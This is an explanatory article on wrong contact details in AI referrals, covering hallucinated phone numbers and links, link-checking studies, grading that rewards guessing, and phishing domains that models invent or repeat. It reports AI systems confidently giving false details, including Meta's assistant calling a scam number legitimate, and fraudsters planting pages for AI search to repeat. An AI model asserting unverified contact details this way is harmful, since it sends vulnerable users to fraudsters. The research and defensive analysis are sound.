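# Wrong Links, Phone Numbers and Office Names in AI Referrals

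## How AI systems produce contact details, and how these go wrong

AI chatbots and search assistants often send people elsewhere for help, a standard safety measure called a *referral*. When a user asks about a voting deadline, a locked account or thoughts of suicide, the system may give a short answer, or none, and then name an office, a helpline or a website. The *pointer* is the web address, phone number, street address or office name that the user follows. The *authority* is the organization the pointer is meant to reach, such as an election office or a crisis line. If the pointer is wrong, the referral fails even if the rest of the advice is sensible.

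In July 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, asked five chatbots 77 questions about voting with a disability. Llama 2, an early model from Meta, gave a phone number for the elections office in Medford, Massachusetts, that belonged to the city's Electrical Department. *Generating Confusion* (Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper, 2024) counted this among the relatively minor errors. A wrong number matters more when the system has declined to answer and the referral is all the user gets. In a test of suicide-related questions led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a research organisation, ChatGPT sometimes refused to answer directly and suggested a hotline. It consistently gave an older number instead of 988, the current US crisis line, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*.

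### Why systems refer people onward

AI systems have good reason to refer people to the responsible authority, because rules about voting, work or benefits differ from place to place and change often. The authority has the current rules, can ask follow-up questions, and is accountable for its mistakes. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that chatbots are no substitute for a state or local election office. In *Using AI for help with workplace questions*, Australia's Fair Work Ombudsman warns that AI answers may be outdated or not apply to Australian workplaces, and recommends its own information instead.

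Referral also lowers the number of wrong answers, but it leaves more questions unanswered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to give a substantive answer, or redirected the user, in 49% of its replies to Linzer and colleagues. It gave incorrect information in 26%, compared with 35% to 59% for the other four models. Linzer and colleagues still counted evasive replies as a failing, because a voter who gets no answer may not vote, but they acknowledged that an evasive reply can be better than a misleading one.

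All this assumes that the referral is correct and that the user can tell when it is not. In the same study, when the questions asked for authoritative sources, almost half of the answers contained incorrect information, including wrong page names and links and an organisation that does not exist. Most people who need a referral do not already know the number, so they cannot tell a wrong one from a right one by looking at it.

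### Three routes into an answer

A pointer can reach an answer by recall, by search or by insertion.

In recall, the model produces the pointer from its training alone. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, but it doesn't give the model a directory in which to look up numbers. The model writes a phone number as it writes anything else, one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it.

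A *search-augmented model* runs a web search and writes its answer from the results. Copying a number from a page is far easier than recalling it, but if the page is wrong, the copied number will be too. In *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked seven models about well-known brands and found that 59% of the cited sources were third-party sites, where a number may be old or a fraudster's. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have repeated scam numbers in this way. Android Authority also reports a complaint that an Overview sent one company's customers to an unrelated business.

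With insertion, ordinary software, rather than the model, adds the pointer from a list. Some companies attach pre-written text or a pop-up to questions about elections. Tests that query the model directly, without its public interface, may miss these additions. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a small Tamil-language model, recommends a similar approach for crisis lines. Its developers trained the model to give India's Tele-MANAS helpline and the emergency number 112, but they also advise anyone building on it to have the application show crisis resources itself. *HalluDetect* (2025), on a consumer-complaints chatbot, describes a halfway arrangement in which a second model corrects drafts. That model's instructions include a fixed line with the National Consumer Helpline's numbers. It must leave that line unchanged and remove any other contact number or address that appears in neither the supplied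 documents nor the conversation. The fullest form of insertion uses a *verified directory*, a maintained list in which someone has checked each pointer with the body it belongs to.

Users can rarely tell how an AI system produced a contact detail. A model with a search tool may still answer from memory, and a phone number looks the same whether the model recalled it or looked it up.

### Why recall fails on exact strings

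Most prose is still useful with a small error, such as a clumsy word in a summary of absentee voting, but a phone number with one wrong digit either doesn't work or reaches someone else. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit number right 99% of the time, independently, the whole number is right about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power), so about one number in ten is wrong. In practice, the errors cluster in the last four digits. The area code can be inferred from the town and will have appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, but the last four digits can't be inferred from anything else.

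Web addresses go wrong differently because they do follow patterns. A model trained on thousands of town websites can combine a town's name with words like "clerk" and "absentee" to produce an address that looks ordinary. Sometimes the page exists, but the address looks just as official when it doesn't.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a mathematical account of this weakness in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to cover questions and the reply "I don't know". The argument concerns the base model, which is produced by the first stage of training, when a model learns the statistics of a large body of text. The 2025 paper uses birthdays as its running example. The model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates,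 all wrong.

The argument starts with arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a person's birthday from their name, so a model can reliably give the date only if its training text included it. The proof uses a method from Alan Turing to estimate the share of such facts missing from the text. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text estimates the share that the text lacks.

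The other ingredient is calibration, which means, roughly, that the model's probabilities match real frequencies. A calibrated model has to leave some probability for birthdays it never saw. It has no means of picking out the true ones, so that probability spreads over every possible date, and for each person 364 dates are wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

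error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, E the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N the number of training examples, and δ the miscalibration. Take phone numbers in which only the last four digits are arbitrary, so that E is 9,999, and let s be 20% and N 100 million. The two middle terms come to about 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a floor of roughly 18.5% less δ. Ordinary training keeps δ small: if it were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would find that improvement.

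The result has limits. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that one of the original bounds becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the pool of unseen statements, without a further assumption about how probabilities are distributed. Phone numbers fit the idea of an arbitrary fact well, but web addresses less so. Models also seldom err on facts that appear often, so a national emergency number is fairly safe, while the number of a small town's clerk, which may appear on two or three pages, is not.

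The theorem also doesn't apply to every system. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial one that never invents anything. It answers questions stored in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't designed to match the statistics of text. The same can be true of a chatbot that looks up phone numbers and says so when it can't find one. The second stage of training, which turns a base model into an assistant, could teach a chatbot to do this.

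Models often guess when they are uncertain, and "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes this to grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is 9 points at a threshold of 90%. For a model with 60% confidence in a clerk's phone number, guessing has an expected score of 0.6 under ordinary grading and −3 under the proposed scheme. Search does not remove the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

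### Five kinds of error

Suppose that the elections office of Riverton, an invented town, answers the phone at 555-0142. A referral can go wrong in five ways.

- A *fabricated* pointer is one the model made up, which never belonged to the authority. The answer gives 555-0187, a number the office has never had.
- An *outdated* pointer was once right. The answer gives 555-0110, which the office gave up when it moved last spring.
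- A *misdirected* pointer is real and working but leads to the wrong body, person or country. The answer gives the elections office of another Riverton, two states away.
- A *planted* pointer is a false one that somebody put on the web for AI systems to repeat. A fraudster posts a "Riverton voter helpline" on a dozen forums, and an AI summary copies it.
- A *missing* pointer is no usable pointer at all. The answer says "contact your local election office" and stops.

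The Medford number was misdirected. It was a real city number, so Linzer and colleagues did not count it as a hallucination. They also found it hard to tell whether some wrong details were fabricated or had once been true and were now outdated.

Fabricated and misdirected pointers can be hard to tell apart, since a made-up number may happen to belong to a real person. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records that in 2025 Meta's assistant on WhatsApp gave a private individual's number to a user who was trying to reach a train company. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (November 2026) reports that a Spanish engineer received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses, after Gemini Flash and ChatGPT gave out the engineer's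 personal number. An outsider who can't trace how the model arrived at a number can see only whom it reaches, so "misdirected" is the safer label. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because rechecking a list every month catches outdated numbers but doesn't stop a model from making up its own.

### The parts of a web address

Three terms help describe errors in web addresses. In the invented address elections.riverton.example/absentee/apply, the *domain* is riverton.example, the name that the town registered and controls. The *subdomain*, "elections", is a label that the domain's owner puts in front of it. The *path*, everything from the first single slash onward, identifies a page on the site.

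Whose site the user reaches depends on which part of the web address is wrong. If only the path is wrong, the user still reaches the town's own site and usually sees an error page, often with a menu that leads to the right place. If the domain is wrong, whoever owns that domain controls what the user sees. The address riverton-elections.example looks close to the real one but is a separate domain that the town may never have registered. If nobody has registered it, and models tend to produce it for the town, it is a *phantom domain*, and anyone may buy it. An address can also mislead by putting a familiar name first, as in riverton.example.votehelp.example, which belongs to the owner of votehelp.example.

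Strictly, an address *resolves* when the internet's naming system can match its domain to a server. Studies of links often use the word more loosely, to mean that a page loads. A *non-resolving link* returns an error or does not connect. Automated checks can count such links easily, which is one reason measured error rates for AI citations so often concern them. A link that resolves may still open last year's form, the wrong county's office or a fraudster's copy of a login page.

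### The chance of reaching the authority

A referral works only if several things happen in turn:

chance of reaching the authority = chance a pointer is given × chance it is right × chance it is followed

The second factor is the chance that a pointer is right once the system has given one, and the third is the chance that the user follows a right pointer. Suppose that 1,000 people ask, the system gives 90% of them a pointer, 80% of those pointers are right, and half of the people who get a right pointer follow it. Then 360 people reach the authority (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). Another 180 people receive a wrong pointer. If they cannot tell that it is wrong, they will follow it at the same rate, and 90 of them will end up somewhere else.

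Suppose the system now withholds pointers it is unsure of, so that only 75% of people get one, but 95% of the pointers are right. About 356 people reach the authority, almost as many as before, while the number who follow a wrong pointer drops from 90 to 19. If a prominent "call now" button in the original system raises the share of people who follow their pointer from 50% to 70%, 504 reach the authority, but 126 follow a wrong pointer. Making a referral easier to follow therefore helps most once the pointers are right. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out people who find the office on their own or who reach it and hear a busy signal.

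The usual advice to users is to check contact details before relying on them. Android Authority recommends calling only numbers from official company websites, which is sound advice for someone who already knows which website is official. Checking a contact detail or link requires another source that the user trusts, so a person who asks an AI system for both hasn't verified anything. A Canadian named Gaudreau found a suspicious-looking Facebook support number through Google and asked Meta's own AI assistant whether it was genuine. The assistant replied that it was "a legitimate Facebook support number", according to Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models. The number belonged to scammers, and when the Canadian broadcaster CBC called it, someone posing as Facebook support answered. Meta told CBC that its assistant "can sometimes provide incorrect information",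 according to heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters*.

A second check helps only if it uses a separate source, such as the number printed on a bank card, a letter from the office, or a directory whose maintainers have confirmed the entry with the office.

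## Links cited by AI search and research tools

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, ran automated checks on links from AI systems that search the web. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not resolve, and 3% to 13% appeared to be fabricated.

The links came from answers to two sets of questions. DRBench has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, and another team had already gathered answers to them from 23 AI systems. Rao and colleagues analysed ten of those systems. They report 53,090 DRBench links, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger number probably includes systems they left out. ExpertQA has 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields. Three models answered these, producing another 168,021 links.

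### How the link test works

Suppose an answer cites riverton.example/absentee/apply, a page on the town of Riverton's website. A program requests the page, and the server returns a code: 200 if it sends the page, 404 if it has no such page, and 403 if it refuses the request. The test counts a link as non-resolving if the connection fails or the code is in the 400s or 500s, except for 403, which many sites return to automated visitors while showing the page to people.

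The program then looks up each link that doesn't resolve in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive holds a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is outdated. If it holds none, the test classes the link as fabricated.

On DRBench, Rao and colleagues obtained these results:

| System | Links | Non-resolving | Fabricated | Outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
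| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
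| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Two of the ten are *deep research agents*, which search and read in many steps and then write a long report with links. The agents fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's product, which fabricated 13.3%, almost three times the rate of the same Gemini model with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, a lower rate than any of the four OpenAI models with ordinary search, so many-step research does not always produce more invented links. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend addresses from several pages it has read, while OpenAI's may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either product to check.

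The four OpenAI search models had no outdated links, since none of their dead links had an archived copy. This would fit models that write addresses from memory even when they have a search tool. The samples are small, though, with only about 110 dead links among the four models.

A low error rate per link can still affect many answers. If each link independently fails 5% of the time, an answer with ten links has about a 40% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Failures probably cluster in certain answers, which would lower that figure. Google's agent averaged 113 links per question, so with 13.3% of them fabricated, a typical report contained about 15 fabricated links. A reader of a long report may not notice one dead footnote. The rate per link matters most to someone with only one link to follow, such as a voter who needs the absentee form.

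Rao and colleagues found that 8.2% of links for ExpertQA questions did not resolve, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. These figures do not separate fabricated links from outdated ones. The rate in healthcare and medicine was 10.8%, with 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One likely reason for the higher rate in healthcare is that health organisations often move or remove pages as guidelines change. The links came from the source lists that the search tools returned, not from the text of the answers, and GPT-5.1's lists averaged 46 links per question. The healthcare figures therefore probably reflect dead pages in search indexes more than links that a patient would have seen.

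All of these models were in use in 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same categories to newer systems. They collected 171,264 real conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also gave 1,000 prompts to 2026 models from the same four companies. In both settings, only 1% to 2% of the cited links were fabricated. At least 95% of cited links came from the search results, and the models supplied the rest from memory. Easier questions may explain part of the improvement, since everyday chats differ from research tasks. The study also leaves out Gemini, whose research agent had the highest rate in 2025.

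### Gaps in the archive

If a real page disappears before the Wayback Machine archives it, the test counts the link as fabricated, which raises the fabrication rate. Rao and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but in the same footnote they call their rates "conservative lower bounds", mainly because of the links that they left out or could not classify.

The count excluded links that returned code 403, some of which might be dead. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, they judged 99.7% not to be dead, so by their figures the exclusion missed almost no dead links. But in 84% of these cases the browser met a paywall, a robot check or a similar barrier, which shows that the site is running but not that the page exists. A made-up article address on a publisher's site could lead to the same screen, so the count may have missed some fabricated links.

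They also point out that 89% of the links with unclear responses, a group that includes the 403s, turned out to be live or blocked. In their view, setting such links aside keeps the count conservative. But the main test sets aside only the 403s. It counts failed connections as non-resolving, which makes the rates too high, because about half of the failed connections in the browser sample led to working sites.

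Gaps in the archive could account for almost all of the links counted as fabricated for OpenAI's agent and the two Claude models, but not for most of Google's. Of the links from OpenAI's agent, 10.1% were dead, including 6.6% that were dead but archived. Even if all of those dead links had once been real, the archive held about 65% of them. If it held the same share of the real pages that Google's agent cited and that later vanished, the 5.2% of Google's links that were dead but archived would represent about 8% outdated links, and the fabricated share would fall from 13.3% to 10.5%. On the same assumption, the rate for OpenAI's agent would fall from 3.5% to zero, and the rates for the two Claude models would fall to about 0.5%.

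The newer data also suggest that fabricated links are over-counted. Some of the links Amani and colleagues classed as fabricated had come directly from search results. Search engines normally list pages they have visited, so these pages had probably existed and then vanished without an archived copy. On balance, the published fabrication rates are more likely to be too high than too low, and they are not lower bounds. However, nobody knows how many invented addresses are behind publishers' robot checks.

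Tools that look for invented scholarly references raise false alarms too. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) withdrew an earlier finding that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The original software had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces joined identifiers to the words after them. Of the 939 flagged references, 652 were real works and none proved to be fabricated. İlter then worked from the papers' source files, checked doubtful cases by hand and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Two of them carried the correct identifier of a real paper, so checking only that the identifier works would have missed them. These references came from papers that people had submitted. Models do much worse when someone asks them for a reference directly. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific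 Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three search-enabled models for the details of 931 papers, and only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. The share rose to 78.3% when software fetched the official record and the model revised its entry to match.

### Checking links before the user sees them

Rao and colleagues also built a free tool called urlhealth. It has 83 lines of code, runs a version of the link test, and labels each link live, dead but archived, likely fabricated, or unknown. Three models answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions with access to the tool. Each model could test its links and replace those that failed, over several rounds if necessary.

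The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the paper's calculation, these are 26-fold, 79-fold and 6.4-fold reductions. GPT-5.1's starting share looks high, because only 8.5% of its links had failed in the full ExpertQA test, even though that test used a broader definition of failure.

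The figures after repair are also inconsistent. The detailed results list 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links as dead but archived and another 1.8% as likely fabricated. Fabricated links are by definition part of the non-resolving total, so that total should be 2.4%, not 0.6%. Perhaps the detailed results include links that the model proposed and later dropped, while the 0.6% total covers only the final answers. This would also explain Gemini's figures (0.7% in the detailed results, 0.1% in the final answers), but it fits Claude's poorly (0.5% in the detailed results, 0.8% in the final answers). The paper's appendix repeats the 0.6% for GPT-5.1 without explaining the difference. If the detailed results do describe the final answers, the tool cut failures by a factor of about seven to ten for each model, which is still a large improvement, but GPT-5.1's failure rate would be 2.4% rather than under 1%.

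The claim of "under 1%" covers only failures that the tool can confirm. The tool could not classify 10% of Gemini's links and about 20% of those from the other two models. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified links from their earlier ExpertQA test in a browser. Of these, 32% opened the page, 57% met a paywall or another barrier, and 11% were dead. If those proportions also hold after repair, dead links in the "unknown" group make up roughly 1.4% to 2.2% of all links.

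A warning helps only if the model acts on it. In an early trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links it had flagged. After as many as 14 rounds, 48 fabricated links remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work. Ordinary software could delete failed links whatever the model does, but the user might then have no link instead of a wrong one. Neither method would catch a working link to the wrong page, including a page that a fraudster has set up on a previously unregistered domain.

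### Working links that do not support the answer

Early AI search tools often failed both to find the right page and to give an address that worked. In 2024 Nieman Lab found that ChatGPT often predicted the most likely address for a news story instead of giving the correct one. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test of eight tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and address.

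The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Of the 200 citations from xAI's Grok 3, 154 led to error pages, which a link checker would have caught. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts, an error a link checker would miss if the page loaded. ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. The researchers ran each query once, some of the publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, and few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, so the results are useful mainly as a record of how these products failed in early 2025.

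The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a test that was closer to ordinary use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot gave to news questions in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average is 18%.

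The test's wording may have made Gemini look worse than it was in everyday use. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". Gemini often responded with a phrase like "according to CBC News" but then linked to another organisation or gave no link. It gave no direct link to any source in 42% of its answers.

Other links worked but had little to do with the answer. One Gemini response credited a claim to Radio France but linked to a video from The Telegraph that contained none of the information. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but used only three. One of the unused pages was a 2012 story about mumps. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". Some assistants also invented links to pages on the broadcasters' sites. Norway's NRK pointed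 out that readers might think it had removed a story without explanation, so a fabricated link can harm the organization it cites as well as the user.

Google's AI Overviews reach far more people. The startup Oumi tested them for The New York Times on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. The Times article, which also appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that accuracy across 4,326 searches rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer Gemini model. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that Oumi could recover the exact passages that the Overviews cited for 1,609 questions. Of these Overviews, 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the cited passages.

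The article also says that correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% with the newer model. According to Webb, that comparison used only 158 questions, and the percentages are shares of all answers. As shares of the correct answers, they are about 42% and 60%. The standard is strict, since one unsupported side detail is enough to fail an Overview. Oumi also checked only the passages Google highlighted, so support elsewhere on the page did not count. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Both objections have some merit, but neither explains why an Overview would cite a page that lacks the relevant fact. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, an Overview answered 1987 instead of 1986. It cited a Facebook post that did not give the date, a travel blog that was vague about it and a Wikipedia page that gave both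 years.

A citation can represent a page accurately and still point to the wrong kind of source. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from specialist online forums to ten search-augmented models and compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. Of these citations, 30.6% misrepresented the page, and 27.1% relied on a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did better on one problem tended to do worse on the other. Claude Haiku misrepresented only 12.3% of its sources but chose unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time, while the figures for GPT-5 were 42.3% and 8.0%. For most models, unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common on high-stakes subjects such as health and money. A small AI model made these judgments, although it agreed well with human reviewers on a sample. For referrals, the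 choice of source may matter more than the wording, because an accurate summary of a blog does little to help a patient who needs a health agency.

### Whether readers click, and whether links raise trust

A good link can also help readers catch a wrong answer. In another of the newspaper's examples, an Overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organisation's own page, which lists Ma as a member.

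Google users rarely click the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

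The gap between 8% and 15% does not prove that summaries discourage clicking, because questions and longer searches produce summaries more often, and people may behave differently after such searches anyway. Pew Research Center also collected the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, so some users may have seen something else. According to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*, Google called the method flawed and the set of searches unrepresentative. Still, even if the true figure were several times higher than 1%, most readers would not be checking sources. The 1% figure is a poorer guide to referrals, because a person with a factual question may be satisfied with the summary, while someone who needs a form or a helpline has to follow the referral to get help.

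Links may reassure readers who never open them. CJR quotes a BBC report's claim that people are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. In a separate BBC survey that EBU cites, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. Neither source isolates the effect of the links, which would require showing people the same answer with and without them.

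People's accounts of how they check references are an unreliable guide to what they do. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invented references, surveyed researchers, and 77% of those who answered the question said they always verify a reference from an AI tool, even when it looks perfect. Rao and colleagues report that 42% in the same survey admitted to copying ready-made reference entries without checking them.

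## Login pages and official company websites

Someone who asks a chatbot where to log in follows the link and types a password into the page that opens. Fraudsters have long used phishing pages, which imitate a real organisation's site, to collect passwords or card details. An AI system can add to the risk by inventing an address that a fraudster might later register, or by repeating one that a fraudster has put on the web.

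### Asking where to log in

In July 2025, Netcraft, a company that finds and removes phishing sites, published an early test in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. It asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the websites of 50 brands. The questions used ordinary wording. In one, the user had lost a bookmark, and in another, the user wanted to make sure they had the official site.

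Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames (domains including any subdomain) across 97 domains. The right brands owned 64 of these domains (66%). Another 28 (29%) were unregistered, inactive or parked with only a placeholder page. The remaining five (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models gave it, so its figures don't support its conclusion that the models gave the right address two thirds of the time. If 100 people ask for the same login page, 90 might get the right address and the other ten might each get a different wrong one. Only 10% of the answers would be wrong, but ten of the 11 different addresses, or 91%, would be. The error rate per answer in Netcraft's test was therefore probably lower than 34%, though nobody outside the company can calculate it.

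Techlicious, a consumer technology site, objected that Netcraft did not say whether it had used a live chatbot, which could have checked its links. Netcraft later described the 2025 systems as "non-browser" assistants, so the test probably measured recall from training. Credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global companies, as expected of models that rely on how often a name appears in their training text.

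AI search can also send users to a fake site that someone has planted, rather than to an address the model invented. When a user asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link led to a working fake built on Google Sites, a free service for making web pages. The bank's real site appeared further down.

Netcraft ran a new test in June 2026 on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which search the web. According to Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, questions about the login pages of large banks and retailers produced 2,905 responses with 20,706 links. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of the responses, or about 50, and made up 0.28% of all links. Perplexity returned the most malicious links. The first link in one Copilot answer led to a copy of the Wells Fargo login page on a misspelled domain. An AI search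 also recommended a fake shop to someone who had asked for the official website of Kohl's, a US department store.

The 34% and 1.7% figures are not directly comparable, because the first test counted every domain that the brand did not own, while the second counted only malicious links and concentrated on very large companies. Netcraft describes a shift from unclaimed domains to live sites that attackers control, but this finding partly reflects what it chose to count. The shift is still plausible, since a system that copies links from search results is less likely to invent them. Netcraft expects attackers to put more effort into pages written to rank well in AI search than into registering domain names that models might invent.

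### Domains that models invent

Unit 42, the research group of the US security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a much larger test of invented addresses in *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026. Its software wrote 685,339 prompts about the websites and online services of 913 brands and sent them to two small, inexpensive models released in April and June 2025. The answers contained 2.1 million unique addresses. Security databases already listed 0.61% of these as malicious, mostly for spreading malware and about a sixth for phishing. Far more, 809,455 or 37%, did not exist.

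Unit 42 found that the path was wrong in 49.7% of the non-existent addresses, the subdomain in 39.5% and the domain itself in 10.8%. Only the last error creates a phantom domain, which a stranger could register.

| | April 2025 model | June 2025 model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent, as a share of unique addresses | 44.6% | 27.5% | 37.3% |
| Wrong path, as a share of non-existent | 56.6% | 34.9% | 49.7% |
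| Wrong subdomain, as a share of non-existent | about 37% | 45.1% | 39.5% |
| Wrong domain, as a share of non-existent | about 7% | 20.0% | 10.8% |

Unit 42 does not give the two approximate figures, but they can be calculated from the others. The April model produced more non-existent addresses, but most of its errors were in the path. The June model invented domains about twice as often, in 5.5% of all its addresses compared with about 3%. If Unit 42 classified the addresses correctly, a developer who compared only the overall rates would have chosen the June model, which was more exposed to fraud.

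Unit 42 also varied the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses each fragment of text. If a model favors one continuation of an address over another by four to one at temperature 1, the odds become about a million to one at 0.1, seven to one at 0.7 and 2.5 to one at 1.5. At those three settings, 34.6%, 32.5% and 43.1% of the addresses did not exist. The models did worse at 1.5, but lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.1 did not help, because the most likely continuation was often wrong too. A model at a low temperature also tends to give the same invented name to everyone who asks.

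### What the 37% measures

Unit 42's figure of 37% overstates how often an ordinary user would meet a non-existent address. Unit 42 designed its prompts to provoke errors, for example by exploiting models' tendency to answer as if a false premise in the question were true. It ignored answers that gave no address or stated that the address was unknown. Like Netcraft, it counted unique addresses, so a correct login page counted once even if it appeared a thousand times. Amani and colleagues found that only 1% to 2% of the links cited by newer chatbots were fabricated, which is a better guide to everyday use.

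Newer models still invent domains when they have to rely on memory. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) asked four models for exactly 50 domains owned by each of 36 heavily phished brands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 82% correct, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 54%. For Fastly, an internet infrastructure company with few public domains, the average across models was only 32%. Asking for exactly 50 names encourages guessing, and people rarely need more than one. But a failed search can also lead a model to guess. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74% from memory and under 5% with a search tool, because the tool often timed out and the model then filled its list with plausible names.

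Unit 42's counts of phantom domains are inconsistent. It reports that 10.8% of the non-existent addresses, or about 87,000, had an unregistered domain, but it also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains from the same set of addresses. Each address contains only one domain that anyone could register, so 87,000 addresses can't yield 250,000 domains. At least 160,000 must come from addresses that Unit 42 classed as path or subdomain errors, which it defines as being on registered domains.

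Unit 42's examples suggest an explanation. One invented address had the subdomain "admin" in front of a postal-themed domain that nobody had yet registered. Unit 42 may have classed such addresses as subdomain errors because of their form, even though the domain was invented too. If so, the 250,000 could be right and the 10.8% far too low. Unregistered domains would then account for at least 31% of the non-existent addresses and about 12% of all unique addresses, rather than 4%, and the comparison between the two models would no longer hold. If the 10.8% is right, the 250,000 is too high by a factor of nearly three or more. The published figures don't show which number is right, so the 250,000 remains uncertain.

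### Whether fraudsters follow the models

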